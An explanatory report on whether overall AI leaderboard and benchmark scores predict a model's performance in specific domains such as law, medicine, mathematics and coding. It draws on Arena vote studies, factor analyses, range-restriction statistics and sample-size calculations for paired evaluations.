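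A few results are too large to be due to chance. The Chinese model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors above its win rate in all other topics. The search covered about 2,800 combinations of model and topic, but even the largest of 2,800 differences produced by chance would almost never be half that size.

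The results are fairly stable when the borders between topics change. The team repeated the sorting with between 100 and 600 narrow topics, each time identifying the prompts in topics whose model rankings differed most from the overall ranking and those in topics that matched it most closely. The classifications agreed for 86% of prompts.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

Minimax-m1's first place in mathematics shows that voters liked its answers. To find out how often voters also choose the correct answer, the Yonsei team had GPT-5.2 pick out the 2,773 prompts with a definite answer from the 8,035 that Arena labels as mathematics. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then graded both replies to each prompt, and the team kept the 2,143 contests in which the two graders agreed.

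Both replies were correct in 67% of these contests, and exactly one was correct in 23%, or about 490 contests. Voters chose the correct reply in only 74% of those 490. They tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations with discounts, taxes or square roots, which are ordinary tasks for an insurer. When both replies were correct, voters still named a winner 56% of the time, so something other than correctness decided those votes.

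The 74% figure is itself uncertain because the markers were AI models. Two models can make the same mistake, and dropping the contests they disagreed on probably removed many of the harder ones, where voters may do worse.

To see how this affects a ranking, suppose two hypothetical models, F and G, meet in 1,000 contests. Model F answers 90% of mathematical questions correctly and Model G answers 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When only one model is right, 74% of voters choose the correct answer and the rest choose the wrong one. When both are right, 56% of voters name a winner, and 60% of those prefer G's style. When both are wrong, voters mark both as bad.

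| | Only F correct | Only G correct | Both correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 180 | 80 | 720 | 980 |
| Votes for F | 133 | 21 | 161 | 315 |
| Votes for G | 47 | 59 | 242 | 348 |

Model G makes twice as many mistakes as F but still wins more votes. Voters' errors halve the advantage F gains from being right more often, so a moderate preference for G's style is enough to outweigh it. This happens most easily between good models, because both answers are correct in most of their contests.

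Real votes on mathematics questions are less misleading than this example. In the Yonsei study, the rank correlation between correctness and preference was 0.71, and minimax-m1 ranked first by votes and fourth by accuracy. But visitors can check a calculation more easily than a legal or medical answer, so their preferences probably match correctness less closely in law and medicine.

Adjusting for style would not be simple either, because voters evidently disagree about what a good explanation looks like. When both answers were correct, 50% of the winning replies stood out for being concise and 48% for elaborating beyond the minimum.

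On questions with no correct answer, a domain ranking cannot measure reliability, and a model's position depends largely on who votes. The Yonsei team also examined 1,158 prompts on political or historical disputes. The model kimi-k2 ranked 16 places lower on these than overall, though the sample was small. In 81 contests with a winner, one reply took a side and the other set out several views. The reply that took a side won 54% of these contests, which is consistent with chance.

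### Arena votes by language

Moondra and colleagues analysed the same release of Arena votes to answer a different question, and concluded that language matters more than the type of task. Because the data are the same, their study does not independently confirm that rankings change by topic.

They sorted the votes by language, by language family, by ten task types such as code and creative writing, and by combinations of these. They then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 388 groups with at least 50 votes. Rankings by language spread the models' ratings up to a hundred times as widely as the global ranking did, and assigned much higher probabilities to the models that won the votes. Rankings by task alone were barely better than the global one. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok 4, third overall,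 came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

If this is right, an insurer with customers in several countries should compare models by language before comparing them by subject. But the method favours small groups, and the language groups are smaller than the subject groups.

Moondra and colleagues scored each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it, rather than on votes held out from the fitting. With 50 votes and 52 models, a model appears in fewer than two contests on average. Linking 52 models on one scale takes at least 51 contests, so 50 votes are too few. In the paper's example from Italian creative writing, voters preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Nova model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitting program still put all four in a single order.

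Sparse data also explain the enormous spread. If model A beat model B in their only contest and neither met any other model, the rating gap that best fits the data is infinite, because every increase makes the recorded vote more probable. The program stops at some large finite gap, which then "predicts" the vote it was fitted to with near certainty. The global ratings run from 867 to 1,144, a spread of 277 points. A spread a hundred times as large would put the odds of the best model beating the worst at more than a trillion trillion to one, and a few dozen votes could not justify that much confidence.

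The same doubt applies to Grok 4's last place. The model came out on 9 July 2025, near the end of the collection period, so it cannot have received many votes in Afro-Asiatic languages.

Groups by task type avoid this problem because there are only ten and each contains thousands of votes. Comparing language groups with task groups therefore also compares small groups with large ones. Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with random groups of votes, whose ratings were much less spread out. This would rule out group size as the explanation for the wider spread if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper does not give their size. It also mentions that opinions within a language family seem to become more mixed as the number of voters grows. Real diversity could cause this, but so could overfitting, which decreases as votes accumulate.

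The claim that language matters more than task type is a plausible hypothesis that has not been fairly tested. A fair test would fit each ranking on part of its votes, score it on the rest, and do the same for random groups of equal size. The paper also selects small sets of rankings so that most voters find one that suits them, but these sets come from the same untested fits.

Several of the paper's figures also make the global ranking look less informative than it is. Moondra and colleagues count a vote for A over B as cancelled if another voter preferred B to A. They put the share of cancelled votes at nearly two thirds in the abstract and at 72.28% in the introduction. Neither figure shows that groups of voters disagree. If the more popular model in a pair wins a share $s$ of the votes, the cancelled share is $2(1-s)$, so 72.28% corresponds to $s$ = 64%, the win rate implied by a lead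 of 100 rating points. The same share of votes would cancel if voters in every language had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model.

The paper also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable because 50 points separate first place from fiftieth. It gives the leader a 53% chance of winning at that gap, but the correct figure is 57%. The error comes from a conversion table that uses the number *e* (about 2.72) as its base, while the Elo scale uses 10. The 50-point gap comes from Arena's website on a later date. In the ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted themselves, the gap is 268 points, which implies that the leader wins 82% of the time, or 66% even with the wrong base.

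They also object that the global ranking gives the winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten. But a 70% chance requires a lead of 147 points, and they acknowledge that Arena deliberately pairs models of similar rank more often. When two models are closely matched, it is not an error for the ranking to give neither a high chance of winning.

### Tests with right answers

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 factual questions in six domains and gives a deployer more information about correctness. Jackson and colleagues had tested 36 models when it launched in November 2025. The leading models in the six domains, as ranked by the Omniscience Index, came from three laboratories.

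| Model | Laboratory | Overall rank | Domains in which it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic | 1 | Law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 2 | Business |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 3 | Health; science, engineering and mathematics |

At that time, the overall leader was the right choice for the insurer's lawyers and programmers, but not for its medical files. Still, the best model for each domain was always among the overall top three. Lower-ranked models shifted more. For example, Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

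The order also depended on the measure. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its "high" reasoning setting) both answered 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, while Jackson and colleagues report 48% for Claude. These rates imply that Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly, GPT-5 49% and Claude 31%. GPT-5 therefore scored about −10 on the index, Grok 4 just above zero and Claude 4.8. A model can lead in law on this index because it answers more legal questions correctly or because it abstains more readily.

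With an average of 1,000 questions per domain, a score near zero has a margin of error of about five index points either way. Claude's overall lead was smaller than that, so narrow leads within a domain might disappear with a new set of questions. Ten repeated runs gave almost identical scores, but this only shows that a model answers the same questions consistently. The benchmark's public sample has 600 questions, or about 100 per domain, which raises the margin to about 16 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against using this sample to draw conclusions about domains. All the questions are in English, and many sources come from English-speaking countries, so a lead in law may not extend to legal systems elsewhere.

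Newer models have since replaced those in the table. As of September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page for the benchmark lists GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Its written summary names leaders only for the test as a whole. Results by domain appear in a heat map that colours each domain on its own scale, from red for the worst model to green for the best, so the same shade of green in law and in health can stand for very different scores. Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy, with 67%. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but that does not necessarily make it useful.

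The two leading models currently rank in opposite order on Epoch AI's indexes for math and software engineering. Lee reports the scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| | Overall (ECI) | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 (a record) | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

An insurer that wants a model to fix bugs would do better with Claude Fable 5.1, which leads GPT-6 Astra by three points on software, although GPT-6 Astra has the higher overall score. If the software scale works like the general one, the slopes that Epoch estimates for WeirdML and ARC-AGI imply that a three-point lead corresponds to between 6 and 16 percentage points on a benchmark whose difficulty is close to the models' capability. GPT-6 Astra's two-point overall lead is less certain, because Mantell and Stewart (2026),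 in the 23 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than Lee does.

The analyst firm SemiAnalysis also found this weakness in the next version of the OpenAI model. Its GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. GDPx averages only about 19 tasks per domain, so this result would be weak evidence by itself. But Epoch's scores, which come from other tests, show the same pattern, making a strong overall rank with weaker software engineering one of the better-supported patterns among current models.

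The overall GDPx ranking also reflects its publisher's priorities. SemiAnalysis chose the domains where it expects the most capable models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate.

### Uneven results within one benchmark

A domain score is an average, so it can hide differences within the domain. When the Yonsei team let ten practitioners explore the Arena votes, one who was choosing a model for teaching mathematics noticed that minimax, which voters ranked first in mathematics, did poorly at comparing decimal numbers.

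Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of such unevenness, which they call HARMONY. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value is meant to show that a benchmark's average represents all its parts. Suppose a benchmark has $k$ parts, with $w_i$ the share of questions in part $i$, $s_i$ the model's score there and $\mu$ its overall score. HARMONY, written $H$, then follows in three steps:

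$$K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The first step gives each part a closeness value $K_i$, which is 1 if the part's score equals the overall score and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. The second multiplies each part's closeness by its size and rescales the results into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. The third calculates the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. The width $b$, which determines how quickly closeness falls, is 1.48 times the median distance of the parts' scores from their own median, with a minimum of two percentage points.

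In the invented insurance test, Model A scored 90% in coding, 70% in medicine and 60% in law, for an overall score of 83%. The median score is 70%, and the distances from it are 20, 0 and 10 points, so $b$ is 14.8 points. The values for closeness to the overall score are 0.80, 0.46 and 0.09. Multiplying these values by the domains' sizes gives shares of 85%, 14% and 1%, and HARMONY is 0.43. The other rows of the table show how HARMONY responds to changes.

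| | Scores in coding, medicine and law | Sizes of the domains | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90%, 70%, 60% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.43 |
| Half the differences | 85%, 75%, 70% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.43 |
| Model B | 80%, 80%, 80% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.73 |
| Model A on a balanced test | 90%, 70%, 60% | one third each | 0.89 |

Model B is equally good in every domain but gets only 0.73 because coding dominates the test, while Model A gets 0.89 on a balanced test despite a 30-point range. Halving the differences between domains leaves HARMONY unchanged, because $b$ shrinks along with them. This is partly intentional, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues want to describe how performance is distributed rather than how large the differences are. However, a deployer needs to know the size of the differences, which a plain list of scores by domain shows better than HARMONY does.

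Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 openly available models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. For each model, a program grouped questions on which the model distributed its probability over the possible answers in a similar way, so each model had its own groups, which were not based on subject. HARMONY differed considerably between benchmarks. Benchmarks with lower average HARMONY also tended to vary more between models (correlation −0.79), so a benchmark's average score can represent one model's abilities well and another's poorly.

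They then removed questions that closely resembled others, so that large groups of similar questions wouldn't dominate the average. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, shifted substantially, often by more than chance could explain. Some of this difference comes from the procedure, because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, so those averages could change more. The PubMedQA result still matters to the insurer, because a model's single score for "medicine" can change noticeably just because the test contains fewer near-duplicates.

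### Graded work and voting information

Multiple-choice questions and factual recall are a small part of most jobs, so Epoch AI gave AI models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first among six models in the October 2026 round, at 65%.

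The next versions of the two models did not tie. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees. The two models are roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, so a deployer with work like Epoch's could not have learned about this gap from the index. However, the comparison used only 11 equally weighted tasks, and going from zero to full marks on two of them would raise a model's score by about 17 points. A different selection of tasks could therefore have produced a much smaller or larger gap.

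Claude did far worse on another kind of question that same autumn. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on voting logistics. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, says that 14% of all answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

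Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the company's developer interface rather than the ordinary chat website. The nonprofit answered that it had got similar results on the website. If so, the interface does not explain Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

These figures describe chatbots rather than models alone. A chatbot may run a smaller model than the one at the top of a leaderboard, and its answers on deadlines and polling places also depend on whether it searches the web and which pages it finds. The test is therefore weak evidence that Claude models know less about elections than OpenAI's. The combined result is still what matters to someone looking for a polling place. But an insurer that builds its own system on a developer interface must add search and safeguards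 itself, so its error rate could be higher or lower than that of any chatbot in the test.

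## How well does the overall score predict performance in a single domain?

A model's overall score often roughly predicts its score in a single domain, and models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too. Domain reversals stand out because they break this strong pattern.

Epoch AI measured this pattern on 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. For each pair of benchmarks, it compared how the models tested on both ranked. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A ranking on one coding test predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts the ranking on another coding test.

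Epoch AI swaps the two medians in one sentence of its data page. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the page's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 for pairs within a category. Elsewhere on the page, Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17.

The overall score is an even better predictor. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are slightly inflated because each benchmark is also an input to the index.

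### One factor behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single *general factor* influenced all the scores. Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI, with models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests.

A common method is *principal component analysis*. It looks for the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. Suppose many models have taken a mathematics test and a coding test, and the two correlate at 0.68. Rescale both scores, $x$ and $y$, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The total variance is then 2, and the method divides it as follows:

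$$\text{variance of } \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2} = 1 + 0.68 = 1.68, \qquad \text{variance of } \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2} = 1 - 0.68 = 0.32$$

The first component is in effect an overall score and explains 84% of the variance. The second explains 16% and is the difference between mathematics and coding. A deployer who wants a model only for bug fixes needs both components, but a single-number leaderboard shows only the first.

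More benchmarks produce more components, each capturing as much as possible of the variation left by the earlier ones. *Factor analysis* is a related method that separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each. When there is one factor, a benchmark's *loading* is its correlation with that factor.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, coding, long documents and the use of software tools, yet a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. The share for individual benchmarks ranged from 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (loading 0.77), to 89% for GPQA Diamond, a science test (loading 0.94).

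A newer snapshot of the same leaderboard, from July 2026, gives a similar result. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on each of 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79% of the variance. The second figure adds little evidence because it mostly follows from the first. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks correlates at $r$, the first component's share is $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$, which is 81% for 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79.

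Zhu's prediction test is more informative. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling banking requests. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11 benchmarks. That average explained 77% of the differences between models that were not used to fit the prediction. Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure only to 81%. The test was somewhat easy because the 11 benchmarks always included the other three work benchmarks, but it still shows that a simple average predicts much of the difference between models on a benchmark it does not include.

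Correlated test scores don't prove that models have a single underlying ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence", a statistical regularity (the first component of a set of tests) and a cause that would explain why the tests correlate. The regularity can exist without such a cause.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But for an insurer with an obscure task that no developer has worked on, a high overall score would predict good results only in the deep world.

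### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI also looked at what remains after the general component. That component explained about half of the variance in the data behind Epoch's index, less than in the studies based on Artificial Analysis. Epoch's data cover a wider mix of tests, including video, games and computer use, so the share explained depends partly on which tests are included.

The second component had these weights on the benchmarks that mattered most to it:

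| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

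A model scores high on this component if it is better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

Epoch AI does not say what percentage of variance Claudiness explains, and it calls the component borderline significant when compared with random data. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make related models look more alike than their tests show. But the pattern fits later results, in which GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering.

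Other analyses find more dimensions. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills. The legal tasks loaded on different factors. A test on contracts loaded on a factor for general language understanding. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, shared a factor with medical exam questions, and a third legal test loaded on graduate-level reasoning. Many of the models are now old, but if the pattern holds for current ones, "law" is not a single skill, and the insurer's lawyers may need one model for reading contracts and another for difficult arguments.

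Maimon and colleagues also show two models with almost equal Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, but quite different skill profiles. Across the 13 models that had Arena ratings, the average score on the eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with the rating. Scores on the skill for precision and exact figures correlated only weakly with the rating, though 13 models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

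The number of skills found depends heavily on the method. In Zhu's data, a standard test against random numbers supports one factor, while a criterion that rewards closer fit gives four. Eight factors are therefore a convenient description, and another team with the same scores could reasonably have reported three.

Some abilities seem only loosely connected to the general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds a common factor in the creative work of 83 models that remains after adjusting for reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes in a picture, and found a correlation of just 0.09 between scores on these puzzles and the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved only 28%. The correlation is based on ten models, so the true value could be as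 high as about 0.7, but the gap between these two models is too large to be chance.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is named for. Kearns (2025) explains two classic requirements in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*), and they should do so more strongly than with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If a mathematics test correlated with a history quiz as strongly as with another mathematics test, there would be little reason to call it a test of mathematics.

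By these standards, Epoch AI's benchmarks do well on agreement and poorly on discrimination. Squaring the median correlations suggests that two benchmarks from the same category share roughly 62% of their variance, and two from different categories share roughly 46%. Most of what two coding benchmarks have in common, they also share with tests of mathematics and reasoning. This supports relying on an overall score but weakens the case for relying on a domain score, because much of a domain score may reflect general ability rather than skill in that domain.

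Benchmark developers often do not check whether their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences. According to Zhu's summary, only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

The format of the answers can affect a model's ranking more than the subject does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with those from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, on the same benchmarks. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where models had to write out an exact label. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM first showed the models worked examples, which taught them the expected format. The insurer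 would therefore learn more about a model's formatting than its legal ability from a legal test that marks a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

### Why close rivals change places

These studies calculate correlations across models that vary widely in ability. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order. A deployer chooses among a few recent models of similar ability, and the same correlation is much less useful for telling those apart.

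Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. Put the overall score and the domain score on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and let $r$ be their correlation in the wide pool. The part of the domain score that follows the overall score has a variance of $r^2$, and the remainder, which the overall score cannot predict, has a variance of $1 - r^2$. Now keep only models that are close in overall score, so that the spread of those scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was. The predictable part shrinks to $r^2u^2$, but the remainder stays the same. The new correlation is

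$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{r^2u^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.90 in the wide pool, it falls to 0.225 / √(0.051 + 0.19) = 0.46 in a group with a quarter of the spread. The overall score then explains 21% of the variance in domain scores, compared with 81% in the wide pool. The drop comes only from comparing a narrower group of models, since the models and tests themselves are the same. A correlation of 0.68 would fall to 0.23 in the same way.

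The same reasoning gives the chance that the model with the higher overall score is worse in a given domain. If its overall lead is $\Delta$ standard deviations, and the unpredictable parts follow a normal distribution,

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Overall lead, in standard deviations of the wide pool | Chance of reversal if the correlation is 0.90 | If it is 0.68 |
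|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1 | 7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 47% |

The gap between the leading models is usually near the bottom of this table. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models on Epoch AI's index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. If the standard deviation of the 198 scores is at least 10 points, the lead was at most 0.1 standard deviations, and GPT-5.5 Pro had at least a 44% chance of beating Claude Fable 5 on a typical benchmark. Mantell and Stewart also report that GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

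*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something. It compares the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. The two rankings correlate at 0.92 and have the same top five models. However, the model listed as Sonnet was second on the benchmark and fifth on real changes, because the scores in the middle of the real-change ranking were almost equal.

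The formula assumes that the unpredictable part is as large among the best models as among the rest. It could be smaller, for instance if the best models all score close to 100%, but benchmarks are also worse at distinguishing models at that level. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examines five benchmarks question by question and finds that each gives the least information about the models at the top of its range. On one benchmark, where the models are close in ability, the correlation between the share of correct answers and estimated capability is only 0.21.

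The general factor weakens but doesn't disappear when researchers remove differences due to model age or size. The weakening is as expected if wide pools inflate the factor.

- Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models, most of them now obsolete, on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.
- Zhu did the same with the 96 configurations from 2026, and the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty is large, since the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points.
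- Kearns used 19 subtasks of an older reasoning benchmark and 4,395 open models from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such data, which explained 72% of the shared variance, is largely a proxy for model size. The evidence for this is mixed, because the factor correlated with size but also split into smaller factors when Kearns rescaled the scores without using any information about size.

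So among models of the same age, those with higher overall scores still tend to do better in most domains. But even a pool adjusted for age includes small, cheap models as well as flagships. An insurer choosing among three flagships is comparing models with a narrower range of ability, so it should expect lower correlations than any of these studies report.

Krakauer also calculated the average correlation between four benchmarks within separate periods. It was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.43 for those from September 2024 onward, which Krakauer reads as a sign of growing specialisation. Range restriction could produce the same drop if the later models were closer in ability. The later period includes only four models, too few to distinguish between the two explanations or even rule out chance.

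### When the overall score is enough

The overall score is most trustworthy when the gap between models is large. If one model is two standard deviations ahead, a reversal on a typical benchmark is very unlikely, so the insurer can drop the weaker model without testing it on law or medicine. Part of such a gap may reflect age, since release date and scale alone explained 46% of the differences on Zhu's work benchmarks. The gap is still real, but this is why Zhu advises buyers choosing among current models to compare those from the same release period.

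The overall score is also useful in a domain that nobody has tested. If the insurer wants summaries of handwritten claims from the 1970s and has no results for any model, the overall leader is the best guess, but its lead there will probably be smaller than on the leaderboard. With a correlation of 0.68, an overall lead of one standard deviation becomes an expected lead of 0.68 standard deviations in the domain. The correlation may be lower for unusual tasks. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), where models had to predict their own behaviour, the correlation with general ability was 0.59.

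A lead of a point or two in overall score is almost no help in predicting which model will do better at law or bug fixing, and even a modest test in the domain can be more informative. Correlations found among general-purpose models also cannot predict how a model built for one field will perform. For example, AlphaGo beat the best human Go players in the 2010s but would have scored zero on every other test.

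The overall score is weakest as a guide to reliability, because most of the benchmarks behind it count correct answers and don't measure how a model behaves when it fails. Even a strong model can be inconsistent. Haznitrama and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an easy search game with pictures three times under identical conditions. Its average score was 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38 between runs, so a single run could have produced a very high or very low score.

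## How much evidence is needed to trust a domain ranking?

For closely ranked models, a test in one domain can be a better guide than the overall score, but only if it has enough questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions split into ten equal domains has 100 in each. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so each domain score is about three times as noisy as the overall score.

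### What 100 questions can show

Suppose the insurer gives two models 100 legal questions each, and one gets 88 right and the other 82. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions that someone could have asked. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on the draw and the score on all of them. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly,

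$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 85% on 100 questions, this gives a standard error of 3.6 points. The gap between two models' scores includes the error in each, so its standard error is √(3.6² + 3.6²), or about 5 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±10 points. In the insurer's test, the true gap could be anywhere from a 16-point lead for the first model to a 4-point lead for the second.

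A planned test should also be large enough to find a gap that really exists. Its *power* is the chance that it does. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions must be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap to be found and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. If each model answers its own set of questions and both score near 85%, the variance is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Finding a 3-point gap then takes about 2,200 questions per model. Finding a gap half as large would take four times as many.

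### The same questions for both models

Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the gap between them. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. If Model A answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and Model B answers 77, the 8-point gap is the number of questions only A got right minus the number only B got right.

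| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fails wherever A fails | 77 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 0.8% |
| They often fail on different questions | 69 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 15% |

The scores are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that A is better. The two cases look the same on a leaderboard that shows one error bar per model, so the insurer needs the results for each question.

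*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39, in 40 comparisons between older open models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used a much larger set of model pairs and reached a similar rule of thumb, that pairing roughly halves the variance of the gap on many benchmarks. The next table applies that rule to two models that score near 85%.

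| Questions | Margin of error, different questions | Margin of error, same questions | Gap found with 80% power, different questions | Gap found with 80% power, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 points | 7.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 2,200 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Models also give different answers when asked the same question again. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points,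 and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The first few repeats help most. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to certain. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and collecting four cuts it in half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce data noise.

### Related questions

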